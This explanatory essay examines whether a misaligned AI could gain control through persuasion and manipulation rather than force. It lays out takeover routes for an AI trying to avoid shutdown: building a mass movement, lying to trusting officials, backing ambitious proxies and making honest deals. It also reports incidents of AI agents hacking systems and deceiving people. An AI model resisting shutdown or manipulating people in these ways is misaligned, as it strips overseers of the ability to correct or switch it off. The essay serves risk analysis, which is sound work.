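# Could a misaligned AI gain control through influence instead of force? The evidence from thought reform and cults

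## Gaining control through people instead of force

An AI system could in principle take control of humanity's future without weapons or sabotage, by getting people to act on its behalf. They might vote the way it favoured, build what it asked for, defend it against critics, or leave it running while they could still switch it off. TakeoverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, a page on a site that tracks dangerous AI capabilities, lists this as one of many ways a takeover might happen.

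The online essay *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* imagines an AI that runs in one large data centre and cannot copy itself elsewhere without losing much of its ability. Its goals require it to keep running, so it rejects any plan that carries even a small risk of shutdown. This excludes the obvious plans, because nobody would let it build a drone factory and people would notice a biological laboratory. Winning over the few employees who control the off switch looks safer, but the company might split over it, and legislators, voters or foreign governments could still force a shutdown. So the AI works on the public. It builds a following, beginning with the people most easily drawn in, and institutions then find it in their interest to side with its followers. By the time anyone proposes switching the AI off, a large part of the population would object. In an earlier version of the essay,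 the AI tries something more direct only after reaching this point.

The essay is "very uncertain" about all this, and concedes that the scenario needs AI progress to stall for a long time at a level where systems understand people extremely well but cannot safely seize infrastructure. It also needs one system to be well ahead of its rivals. Many people in the industry expect no such stall. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports that people in San Francisco talk of self-improving AI as perhaps a few months away. If they are right, the slow cultural campaign is the least likely form of the scenario, though an AI that needed help from fewer people, for less time, would need a shorter stall.

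### The basic terms

A *misaligned AI* is a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The AI in the data centre is misaligned because its makers never meant it to put its own survival ahead of their right to turn it off. *Disempowerment* is a lasting loss of people's ability to decide what happens to them and to correct or switch off AI systems. Losing one vote on AI regulation is an ordinary political defeat. It would be disempowerment if no later vote could change the outcome because the officials responsible for carrying out that vote now take their instructions from the AI.

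*Influence* is any way of changing what people believe, want or do without physical force. It includes inducements, so an AI that pays a contractor to install extra servers has influenced the contractor, even if it never offered an argument.

One example can distinguish the remaining terms. Suppose an engineer has the job of retiring an old model, and the model must stay on to achieve its goals. The model might show the engineer test results in which its replacement fails. If the results are genuine, and the engineer can check and disregard them, this is *persuasion*, which is influence that works by giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. This is still persuasion even if the model's motives are bad. If the model forges the results or exploits the engineer's loneliness, this is *manipulation*, which works by deceiving people or by bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in their judgment.

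Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, define AI manipulation in much the same way, requiring a hidden objective. The wider definition also covers an AI that states its objective openly and uses guilt to achieve it. They built a chatbot that gave everyday advice while pursuing a harmful objective it did not disclose. In their pilot interviews, one volunteer described "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

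Suppose the engineer gets tired of arguing and postpones the retirement, but still privately thinks the model should go. That is *compliance*, doing what is asked whether or not one believes in it. If the engineer changes jobs, loses all contact with the model and a year later is still campaigning to keep it running, that is *conversion*, a change of belief and loyalty that outlasts the pressure behind it. The model may not need conversion. Compliance on the right day could be enough, provided the model can keep up the pressure or gain something irreversible before the pressure lapses.

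### Four conditions

For influence to end in disempowerment, four things have to hold:

1. The AI has access to people, directly or through other people.
2. The contact changes what those people do.
3. What they do makes a difference to who holds control.
4. Nobody notices the change and reverses it in time.

The scenario fails if any one of these conditions fails. An AI that only exchanges data with other software has nobody to influence. An AI that talks to millions of people gains no control if it doesn't change their behaviour, or changes only which films they watch. If it wins over a whole government department but an audit undoes the damage the following month, people keep control.

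Arguments for the scenario often establish one condition and assume the rest, but even modest doubt about each condition greatly lowers the chance that all of them hold. If each of the four conditions had a 70 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it held, the chance of all four would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. These figures are only illustrative and cover a single attempt. An AI that could try repeatedly, with different people, would have better odds, unless the discovery of one attempt stopped the others.

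The conditions also conflict. Influencing more people makes it more likely that their actions will matter, but also that somebody will notice. Approaching three well-placed officials is much easier to hide, but the attempt then depends entirely on those three.

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* addresses this tension by arguing that people are much more alert to open threats than to slow shifts in belief. It also claims, without giving a source, that 25 to 30 per cent of the public readily takes up fanatical new beliefs. In its scenario, though, opponents can see the movement around the AI but lack the political strength to act against it. The fourth condition therefore has two parts, because people must also be able to act on what they notice.

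Noticing manipulation helps people resist it, at least in a laboratory. In the main experiment by Smith and colleagues, 488 people took advice from the chatbot with the hidden objective. For some of them, the interface labelled the manipulative tactics during the conversation and explained what the chatbot stood to gain. Their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people who saw no labels, though outside an experiment somebody would have to supply the labels.

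### Neighbouring scenarios

**Force and sabotage.** In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's test agents hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and exposed its internal infrastructure, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). The agents got in by attacking software and didn't have to change anyone's mind. Real incidents can mix force and influence, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) mentions a similar episode at Anthropic in which the agents tricked people instead. A workable test for mixed cases is whether the plan would still succeed without the human who cooperated; if it would, influence was incidental.

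**People using AI on other people.** A party that uses a chatbot to win an election is exercising human influence with a new tool, for its own goals. The most serious form of this is a seizure of power. *AI-enabled coups*, a report from the research group Forethought, considers how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to stage a coup. It names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the most likely to try. The report starts from the premise that even dictators have always needed other people to keep them in power. An AI workforce loyal to one leader would remove that need. This is almost the reverse of the influence scenario, in which the AI depends on human cooperation and has to obtain it.

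A misaligned AI gaining control through people might be hard to distinguish from people using an AI to gain control, since both could look like one group of people defeating another. The two can also merge. In the discussion beneath *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, readers pointed out that a company could order its AI to win the public over, with no misalignment involved. Evidence about such campaigns can help us judge whether AI can change what people do, but it cannot show that an AI would do so for its own goals.

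**Gradual disempowerment.** *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without anyone plotting to take it. As AI replaces human labour and thinking in the economy, culture and the state, people have less influence over those systems. Voting and consumer choice count for less, and so does the protection people had because institutions could not run without them. Each step can be a sensible decision by a firm or a ministry. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. It traces one path in which AI pushes people out of paid work until they cannot afford basic needs.

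*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's related fear that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubts that change will come this fast. He told a Harvard audience that if believers in this future had known five or ten years ago what today's AI can do, they would have predicted far more joblessness and disempowerment than has appeared.

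*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts such gradual accounts with older ones, in which an AI seizes power suddenly. Control through influence does not fit neatly into either group. It can be as slow as the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, but a system is steering towards the result. Investigators can look for such a system, and engineers can correct it. When people lose control through thousands of reasonable decisions, no single system is responsible, and the remedies lie in how society adopts AI and provides for the people it displaces.

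Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user even when that makes its answers less accurate. Smith and colleagues note that training on people's preferences can reward it by accident and may leave users more dependent on the model's advice. Sycophancy is hard to classify because it counts as gradual disempowerment if the model flatters out of trained habit, but as influence if the model flatters the people who could shut it down in order to stay on. A single conversation might look the same in either case.

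### Handing over decisions willingly

People might give an AI control because they judge it wiser than themselves. This idea became the subject of a public dispute in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, reported that a common view inside Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, favours giving some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Supporters argue that people should drive far less once statistics show that software drives more safely than they do. Similarly, they say, once an AI demonstrably cures diseases or prevents disasters better than any person, refusing it control becomes irrational or even unethical. Critics told Axios that this is a slippery slope. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be "okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

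Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to attribute such a view to him. He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it do a job. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, quotes him as writing that handing governance to AI is "a terrible idea", and Castro reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei's view is mixed on letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for a handover is a fair inference from Amodei's own writing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies know that a handover is unwanted but have no better plan.

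A willing handover of decisions to an AI belongs to the influence scenario if it is permanent and the AI is misaligned. People who can take the decisions back have only delegated them, as a patient does with a surgeon, but those who cannot have lost control for good, however gladly they gave it up. By definition, people would reject a misaligned AI's goals if they knew them, so they would willingly give it permanent control only if they were mistaken about what it is. A permanent handover to an AI that really is benevolent falls outside the scenario, though it might be wrong for other reasons.

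On the day of the handover, the two could look identical. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people had determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could determine that. The objection is strong here because a persuasive misaligned AI would work to produce exactly that satisfaction. Accident statistics that outsiders collect offer some protection, but the AI's own account of its values offers very little.

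Amodei's distinction helps with easy cases such as driverless cars, which a city can withdraw. It helps less when tasks together amount to control. Amodei singled out one such case, in which AI builds the next generation of AI with too little human supervision.

### Why thought reform and cults serve as evidence

No AI has yet disempowered a society, so any estimate has to rely on the closest human cases. *Thought reform*, popularly called brainwashing, was the programme of confession, study and group pressure with which Communist China tried to change people's beliefs. A *cult* is a group that demands intense devotion and controls much of its members' lives, though many sociologists prefer the term "new religious movement". These are the best-studied attempts to change people's loyalties, and researchers could interview people after the pressure had stopped, when it was easier to tell who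 had converted and who had only complied. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, which already applies the comparison to AI, argues that adults are hard to convert because their existing beliefs resist replacement, and that religions have grown mostly through births, conquest and official adoption. It also expects an AI to have advantages over a human cult leader, because people would more readily accept a god that answers their prayers.

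The analogy is limited mainly because thought reform and cults worked through groups of people, and often through physical control. A prisoner undergoing thought reform could not leave, and cellmates joined in the pressure, whereas a chatbot's user can close the program and ask a friend. High conversion rates among prisoners would therefore be weak evidence of what a chatbot could do. Low rates would be stronger evidence that a chatbot would struggle, because they would mean that even captors often failed. That inference would not hold if an AI could make up for the lack of confinement with something no captor had, such as patient individual attention to millions of people at once.

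## The case that influence could be enough

An AI could try to win control by building a mass movement, becoming a trusted adviser, backing ambitious people, or making offers worth accepting. Writers who think influence could be enough have made a separate argument for each route. The arguments differ in how many people the AI would need and whether those people would have to believe in it. They grew out of an older dispute about whether one person could keep an AI confined.

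### Where the idea came from

One early safety proposal was to run a powerful AI on sealed hardware, connected to the outside only by a text channel to its programmers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied that a sufficiently intelligent AI would talk someone into releasing it. He offered a bet to people who told him that nothing an AI said could persuade them to do so.

In an *AI-box game*, one person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, who alone decides whether to let the AI out. Under the rules Yudkowsky wrote down after his first two games, the players talk by text, and he suggests they do so for at least two hours. The gatekeeper can refuse for any reason or none, but has to keep talking and cannot consult friends. The AI player cannot offer real money or trick the gatekeeper into typing a release by accident. Afterwards both players reveal only the result, so nobody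 can read the transcript and decide they would have held out.

Yudkowsky played the AI in March and July 2002. Both gatekeepers let him out, giving up $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he describes three more games for much larger stakes. He won one, lost two and stopped playing. He denies having used any clever trick. Others have played since, and in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* a player called Tuxedage reports two wins, one as the gatekeeper and one as the AI.

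The first two games are the most informative, because those gatekeepers had said beforehand that they couldn't imagine giving in. They were wrong, and other confident people might be too. But a handful of secret games between volunteers can't show how often a real guard would give in, and Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The games could overstate the risk, because a real guard could walk away or ask a colleague, or understate it, because a real AI might be far more capable than any human player.

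In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo extended the question from one guard to a whole society. He considered software such as chatbots that argue for whatever their owners choose, or programs that coach one person to persuade another. He expected these tools and the defences against them to improve gradually, so that public reasoning would get somewhat worse without collapsing. Even that worried him, because a society that reasons badly is worse at noticing and solving problems with AI. He gave a 5 per cent chance that the issue mattered more than the standard problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

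The essay's full title raises the possibility that persuasion tools could bring about "AI takeover without AGI or agency". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most kinds of mental work as well as people can. Kokotajlo later called that part of the title a mistake. He thought the phrase may have referred to a world in which the followers of an ideology use AI tools to harden their own beliefs and then take over, without any AI pursuing goals of its own. He contrasted this with an AI that has its own goals and persuades people to carry them out. Kokotajlo argued that this would still be an AI takeover, even though the soldiers, managers and engineers would all be human.

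### The movement

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, written in 2025, develops this possibility into an argument with roughly these premises:

1. For a long time, the most capable AI can shape beliefs on a large scale but cannot seize infrastructure without a serious risk of shutdown.
2. It has few rivals or none, so it can afford to work slowly.
3. Its owners let it communicate with very large numbers of people.
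4. Enough people come to support it, for one reason or another, that shutting it down becomes politically very costly.
5. Building this support is less risky for the AI than an open attempt to seize power.

The author thinks people dismiss the idea of an AI gaining control through influence too quickly because they picture it hypnotising everybody. Past ideological movements never needed that, since their members ranged from true believers to opportunists. The AI's movement would have a similar mix. Some followers would revere it, and others would treat the reverence as a metaphor but like the prosperity that came with it. Still others would expect the AI to win anyway and prefer to be on its side.

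Only the first group would have converted. The rest would comply as long as it suited them, so the movement could grow much larger than a sect but might shrink quickly if its benefits stopped. This is the most demanding of the four routes because the AI would need a core of converts and then millions of people with weaker reasons for going along.

The author concedes two assumptions, a long period of intermediate capability and few rival AIs (premises 1 and 2), which are supposed to have the same cause. If each gain in ability takes far more computing power, progress slows, and only a few giant data centres can run the best systems. But slow progress doesn't guarantee a lack of rivals. A commenter on the essay considers a legal limit on the computing power used to train AI. Such a limit would prolong the intermediate period, but many organisations could afford to build systems right up to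 it.

The assumption of few rivals is the weakest of the five. If several AIs could take over and a quicker route than mass persuasion exists, at least one will probably try the quicker route first. The essay's author rates how far each condition already holds, on a scale where 10 most favours the threat, and gives the dominance of a single system only 2 and AI's ability to influence people 3. The influence rating now looks too low, since *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found AI more persuasive than skilled and well-motivated people. The highest rating, an 8, is for how unthinkable it already is to shut AI down in its current form. The author calls all these numbers highly subjective.

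One objection to premise 5 is that building a movement is as risky as seizing power openly. People who would shut down an AI for building weapons might also shut it down for recruiting followers, so a cautious AI would do neither. The author replies that a movement can grow in small steps. Existing supporters help loosen the AI's restrictions slightly, which lets it reach a few more people, who can help loosen them further. The author finds it hard to believe that an AI would ever lack a low-risk step that was slightly useful. Many people in history have also risen from obscurity to lead a nation and changed its values along the way. And the company best placed to intervene might be making money from the AI's popularity.

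This reply shows that each step could be safe, but small risks add up. If every step carried an independent 1 per cent chance of exposure, a hundred steps would carry a 63 per cent chance. The reply does better if exposure need not lead to shutdown:

*chance of shutdown = chance of exposure × chance of shutdown after exposure*

Suppose an AI that secretly builds weapons has a 40 per cent chance of exposure, and exposure always leads to shutdown. Its risk of shutdown is then 40 per cent. A mass movement is bound to attract attention, but if by then only one exposure in four led to shutdown, the AI's risk would be 25 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the author can be right that a movement is less risky overall, even if it is easy to see. The AI would be most vulnerable at the beginning, when it had few supporters to protect it.

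### The trusted adviser

Imagine a politician whose AI falsely reports that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining them. The politician believes the accusation, partly because the AI is nearly always right. They once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. A think-tank report and many letters from constituents also seem to support the accusation, although much of this material came from AI too.

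This example comes from *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 essay which argues that people are wrong to picture a persuasive AI as a salesman. A customer has good reason to distrust a salesman, whereas the politician has good reason to trust the AI. The argument runs as follows:

1. Officials come to rely on AI for much of their information and advice.
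2. The AI is usually right, so officials who trust it do better than those who don't.
3. Officials cannot check everything, and the rare falsehood looks just like the AI's true claims.
4. The people and sources that could correct the falsehood depend on the same AI, or fail to get a hearing.
5. A few such falsehoods, believed by the right people, can do lasting damage to human control.

The first premise is already partly true. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network. The second premise is about competitive pressure. An official who double-checks everything works more slowly than a colleague who trusts the machine, and may lose out to them.

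The AI in this argument doesn't need unusual charm or eloquence, because people would believe it mainly on the strength of its record. It may not have to lie outright. The author suspects that pointing to some true evidence and leaving out the rest would often be enough. This is mostly manipulation, despite the word "persuasive" in the essay's title, because the politician would reject the claim after seeing what the AI had left out.

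The author claims that an AI might convince people of something surprising, such as an old friend's disloyalty, but not that 1 + 1 = 3. The claim is about AI that outperforms people at every job they can do remotely and has made AI research a hundred times faster. It also assumes that the AI is trying hard to deceive, that different AIs may collude, and that nobody has prepared any defences.

An AI seeking control through influence doesn't need a large following, and a handful of well-placed officials might be enough. They only have to act on one false belief, and they don't have to adopt the AI's goals or even know what they are.

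An AI that lies only rarely is less likely to be caught, but it is also limited in what it can achieve. Suppose an official checks one claim in twenty, at random, and a check always exposes a falsehood. One falsehood then has a 95 per cent chance of passing. Ten have a 60 per cent chance of all passing, and fifty have an 8 per cent chance. So the AI has to gain a great deal from very few lies. The essay doesn't explain in detail how dismissing one or more advisers would lead to a permanent loss of control.

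The most doubtful premise, though, is that nobody manages to correct the falsehood (premise 4). In the example, the accused adviser knows the truth and has every reason to protest. The author replies that the politician may treat the protest as one argument among many, and points out how long tobacco executives kept claiming that smoking was safe. A second AI might also expose the first, but the author is unsure whether it would want to or be in a position to notice the lie. Even if the two AIs argued in front of the politician, he or she might just believe the preferred one or dismiss the disagreement as a glitch. These are reasons to doubt that correction would always work, but they don't show that it would usually fail, and the AI needs it to fail every time.

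### The proxy

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, also from 2026, began as a debate between friends. One of them thought that power resembles an efficient market, in which nobody can easily find a bargain that others have missed. Software stays vulnerable until somebody patches it, but people notice strange events, adapt and push back. The author answered by pointing to dictators: if a human being could take over a country, a superintelligent AI could too. The AI would do it through a *proxy*, a person who seeks power with its help. The full argument has five premises:

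1. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon Bonaparte each gained control of a state, and influence over other people was essential to their rise.
2. That degree of control would be enough for the AI's purposes.
3. They succeeded partly through skill and ambition, so their rise was more than luck.
4. An AI could back many ambitious people at once and concentrate on those who made progress.
5. Whoever succeeded would go on acting for the AI.

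The author doesn't expect events to unfold this way and thinks a superintelligent AI would have much quicker options. The author argues only that control through influence is possible, because people have already achieved it.

The author thinks dictators had plenty of control, though a critic might say it was never full because they still had to manage the interests around them. Stalin could order the construction of a nuclear bomb, and an AI whose proxy held such power could have people build whatever it needed to operate without them. Modern surveillance would also make a dictator's subordinates easier to supervise.

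A harder objection is that dictators were lucky. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him the chance to take power. The author replies that an AI could also fail for years, and that AI itself may cause such a crisis, for instance through mass unemployment. Lenin and Hitler both wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. Such open ambition is much more common among dictators than among ordinary people, so it presumably helped them gain power.

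Ambition probably did help dictators gain power, but an ambitious person's chances could still be tiny. Suppose one adult in a thousand has this kind of ambition, half of all dictators have it, and one adult in 100 million becomes a dictator. Ambition then multiplies a person's chances by 500, but only to one in 200,000. An AI that backed a thousand such people would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of success if its help made no difference. Its chance of success therefore depends almost entirely on how much its help adds, which we cannot learn from the history of human dictators. Backing more people also creates more witnesses, any of whom could reveal the arrangement.

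The proxy's loyalty (premise 5) is the weakest point, and the essay hardly discusses it. Ambitious people accept help because they want power for themselves. Once they have it, they need the AI less, and they control the police who could switch the AI off. The AI would have to remain indispensable or get what it needed before the proxy turned on it.

Compliance would be enough at every level. The proxy cooperates out of self-interest, and the population obeys the proxy, perhaps without knowing that an AI is involved. Only one proxy has to succeed, though the AI may have to approach many who fail. The essay also describes a shorter version in which the proxy is the head of an AI company whose products might reach almost a billion people. That person would probably have to sincerely believe that the AI was benevolent, which is closer to conversion.

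### The honest offer

The other three routes all rely on somebody being deceived, or at least on somebody being unusually devoted or ambitious. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that an AI could become powerful by dealing honestly with ordinary people:

1. The easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that really benefits them and show them true evidence that it does.
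2. An AI could find far more actions that benefit both itself and other people than any human could.
3. It could use its share of the gains to obtain more information and access, and so find still more deals.
4. Each person loses by refusing a deal, while one refusal does almost nothing to limit the AI's power.

Binder compares such an AI to a market maker, a trader who stands ready to buy shares from anyone selling and sell them to anyone buying. The market maker produces nothing tangible and profits from the gap between the buying and selling prices, but customers value being able to trade whenever they like. Similarly, a persuader who knows what many people want can arrange exchanges among them and keep a share of the benefit.

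Lyndon Johnson gained power in the US Senate by trading favours, according to the biography by Robert Caro that Binder draws on. When Johnson became leader of the Senate Democrats, the post carried almost no formal authority, and its two previous holders had lost their seats. Seniority largely decided who sat on which committee, so many senators had places they didn't especially want. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as open to trade. Senators got better assignments, and they knew that they owed them to Johnson and that he might withhold the next favour. Many of them disliked and distrusted him, but he became immensely powerful.

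Johnson's case suggests that compliance is enough and that people can keep complying despite open dislike. The AI would need to deal with a great many people, but each would have to do very little.

Binder calls honest persuasion a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be. An AI willing to deceive can also use every honest method, so it should be at least as persuasive as an honest one. Binder expects a sufficiently intelligent AI to be well above human ability at persuasion even if it uses only honest methods.

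Deals that are each good for the person who accepts them can still leave everyone worse off. Suppose a million people can each gain $1,000 from a deal with the AI, but if they all accept, the AI's power will eventually cost each of them $5,000. If the harm grows evenly with the number of deals, each acceptance costs every person half a cent. Anyone who refuses gives up $1,000 to save half a cent, so everyone accepts and ends up $4,000 worse off. Better information wouldn't solve this problem, because people who understood it perfectly would still have no reason to refuse on their own. They would need a law or some other collective agreement.

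The first premise holds only if people's "interests" include whatever they act on, such as comfort and status. Health campaigns often fail to change behavior even when they offer accurate evidence of real benefits. An AI would have to offer people things they want now, which is a narrower set than things that are good for them.

The claim that one AI's gains keep growing (premise 3) is more doubtful. Competition forces market makers to accept smaller profits, and it would likewise force AIs to make better offers. People might also use their own AI to compare offers and bargain on their behalf. Binder acknowledges this but suspects that the smartest AI could turn a small early advantage into a dominant position.

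A misaligned AI would also find it harder to stay honest near the end, because it can't honestly show people that giving up the off switch is in their interests. It would have to conceal its goals or make sure that no single deal looked decisive.

### Combining the routes

An AI could combine several routes to influence. Years of honest deals would make a later lie believable, and a proxy in government could protect a movement while it was still small.

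Although any single attempt must meet all four conditions for disempowerment, having several routes also raises the odds because only one has to work. If each route had an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 34 per cent. But the routes are not independent, because equally capable AIs working against the misaligned one would weaken all of them. These rivals could expose a false adviser, make better offers, support a proxy's opponents or try for power themselves before a slow movement had time to grow.

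## The case that influence would fall short

All four routes assume that an AI could get a lot of help from people. Sceptics reply that people are hard to fool, that societies learn from their mistakes, and that even a brilliant persuader needs somebody to listen. Some add that an AI able to overcome these obstacles wouldn't need to rely on influence, because it would have faster ways to take control.

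### People are guarded

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who wrote the book *Not Born Yesterday*, explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours why he thinks people are more often too stubborn than too gullible. The theory goes back to a paper he wrote with Sperber, Clément and colleagues. *Epistemic Vigilance* proposed that people have mental mechanisms that protect them from misinformation.

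The argument starts from evolution. Communication lasts only if both sides benefit on average, because listeners who usually lost out would evolve to stop listening. For example, some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach. The dogs can treat this as a sign that the gazelle would outrun them, since a sick or injured gazelle couldn't do it. Chimpanzees, which have little reason to trust one another, tend to ignore a person who points something out. Humans rely on other people's words all the time, and Mercier thinks they can do so safely only because they are good at checking what they are told.

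People usually reject a claim that conflicts with what they already believe, unless they hear a good argument for it or trust its source. Trust depends on whether the source is likely to know the truth and has a reason to tell it. For example, someone who trusts a brother completely will still ignore his advice to fold when they play poker against each other.

Advertising and propaganda give people little reason to believe them. People suspect a conflict of interest, know little about the speaker's competence and rarely hear an argument long enough to change their minds. Exhausting people doesn't help, because they become less willing to change their minds when tired or distracted. Mercier therefore dismisses brainwashing as a myth. If convincing fakes became common and no trusted sources remained, he would expect most people to keep their existing views.

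Even an AI that persuaded people might gain little control over what they do. Mercier distinguishes intuitive beliefs, which guide behaviour, from reflective beliefs, which people can hold confidently without acting on them. An employee who sees the boss shredding documents keeps quiet out of fear, but people who say that the CIA organised the September 11 attacks seldom seem afraid that the agency will kill them for saying so. Similarly, an AI might convince millions of people that it was wise without getting many of them to risk their jobs to keep it running.

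Mercier's theory also suggests that an AI could overcome people's wariness by offering both good arguments and a trustworthy record. Unlike a poster, a chatbot can answer objections. Mercier assumes that the philosopher Peter Singer would persuade far more readers if he could talk to each of them. The trusted adviser in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* would have a trustworthy record, and could also filter what officials read.

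A source's motives are also hard to judge when they are hidden. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's book agrees that people resist new ideas by default, but argues that he underestimates self-interested manipulation and deception. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 people in which chatbots steered participants towards sponsored products and few participants noticed. Shopping is an easy case for manipulation, though, because people are less vigilant when a mistake would do them little harm.

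Vigilance makes it hard for a stranger to convert people quickly, but it offers less protection against an adviser with an excellent record. A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* pointed out that human technical advisers often have their own agendas and exaggerate threats in their field, but have not destroyed democracies. The author replied that these advisers could influence only a few decision-makers, who still did nearly all the important thinking themselves. The commenter then agreed that leaders would be tempted to defer to a much more capable AI, but thought it misleading to call this persuasion. Whether or not it counts as persuasion, the danger depends on leaders no longer judging advice for themselves.

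### Society reacts

In the debate about proxies, the friend who compared power to an efficient market was arguing that people defend themselves against tricks for gaining it. People who fall for a trick complain, which puts others on guard. A trick that brought real power would also attract rivals who wanted to copy it or stop it. Easy ways of gaining power should therefore be rare and short-lived.

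In Mercier's example, a town's only newspaper can print a falsehood without anyone correcting it, but if the town has several newspapers, the others will expose it.

A simple warning can also make AI much less persuasive. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) asked 3,208 Americans to discuss politics with a chatbot instructed to change their views. Some first read a few sentences explaining that such systems can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present only one side of an issue. This reduced the change in their views by about 48 per cent. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference, so they could partly protect themselves without knowing its exact aim.

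But about half of the effect remained, even though people read the warning just before the conversation. The warning also didn't significantly reduce their general trust in AI. That is good when a chatbot is useful, but it means people might keep relying on a system after learning that it could manipulate them. Labels worked less well in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, where disclosures like those on shopping sites did not seem enough to make people notice the persuasion.

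Society's reaction also takes time and requires independent sources. If one AI summarised the news for a whole government, or several AIs colluded, officials would have no independent account to compare with what they were told. Lenin and Napoleon took power despite rivals who wanted to stop them. The argument is strongest against a campaign that has to influence millions of people for years, because they would have time to compare experiences. It is weaker against a single deception that causes irreversible damage before its victims discover it.

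### Persuasion may have a low ceiling

Some sceptics suspect that the best human persuaders are already near the limit of what skill can achieve. On this view, persuasion is more like noughts and crosses, where no amount of intelligence lets a player beat someone who makes no mistakes, than like chess, which leaves far more room for skill.

People have always gained from persuading others and from resisting persuasion, so evolution favoured these skills much more strongly than advanced mathematics. An AI may therefore have less room to surpass humans at them. Persuasion is also hard to practise. A chess program can play millions of games and learn the result of each one, but somebody trying to win lasting loyalty may have to wait months for a result, and even then can't be sure whether the approach worked or something else changed the person's mind. Political success is similarly hard to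 interpret. Famous leaders usually rose to power only once or twice, so much of their apparent genius may have been luck.

Mercier expects that even a very advanced AI would not be much more persuasive than the most charismatic people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) also raises the possibility of hard psychological limits on persuasion, although it predicts that AI will become more persuasive in the near future.

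Any ceiling on persuasion must be above the level of expert humans, because AI has already surpassed them. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive each of 275 people was and found that none outperformed the AI. The best of them, an elite debater who had practised against the AI, moved opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 for the AI.

The sceptics can take more encouragement from how the AI won. It averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters they had coached. Its advantage therefore seems to come from supplying more information faster, not from understanding better what moves people. Readers can absorb only so much, so this advantage may not keep growing.

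People who expect AI to be much more persuasive than humans have another reply. No salesman or preacher succeeds with everyone, but most people may be susceptible to somebody. An AI that could imitate whichever persuader suited each listener might persuade more people than any of them, even without improving on any of them at their best. This assumes that the AI could copy what makes them effective. It could probably copy a preacher's style, but much of his influence may come from having known the family for 20 years.

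Even if an AI's power to persuade were limited, it could still influence people by deceiving or paying them. A strict limit would mainly make an AI-led movement less plausible, because such a movement needs a core of converts. It would matter much less for an AI that offered people good deals.

### Attention is scarce

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly points out that participants in experiments have agreed to listen, while a canvasser has to start talking before the door closes. Tadepalli finds no sign that AI persuasion swayed the 2026 US midterm elections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* itself warns that, outside a study,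 people may be least willing to have the long, detailed conversations that persuade them best.

Mercier argues that hiring someone to write an opinion article might cost a few thousand dollars, but getting more than a few hundred people to read it on Facebook would cost a lot of money. Perhaps one in a hundred of those who clicked would finish it. AI makes the writing cheaper but doesn't give readers more time. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. By that estimate, replacing human persuaders with AI saves only about a quarter to a half of the cost.

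Tailoring a message to each person may even make it harder to spread. People often pass on what they hear from the media or the government, but Mercier points out that an argument designed for one person may not interest that person's friends. This is a problem for an AI trying to build a movement, because its followers would have less to say to one another.

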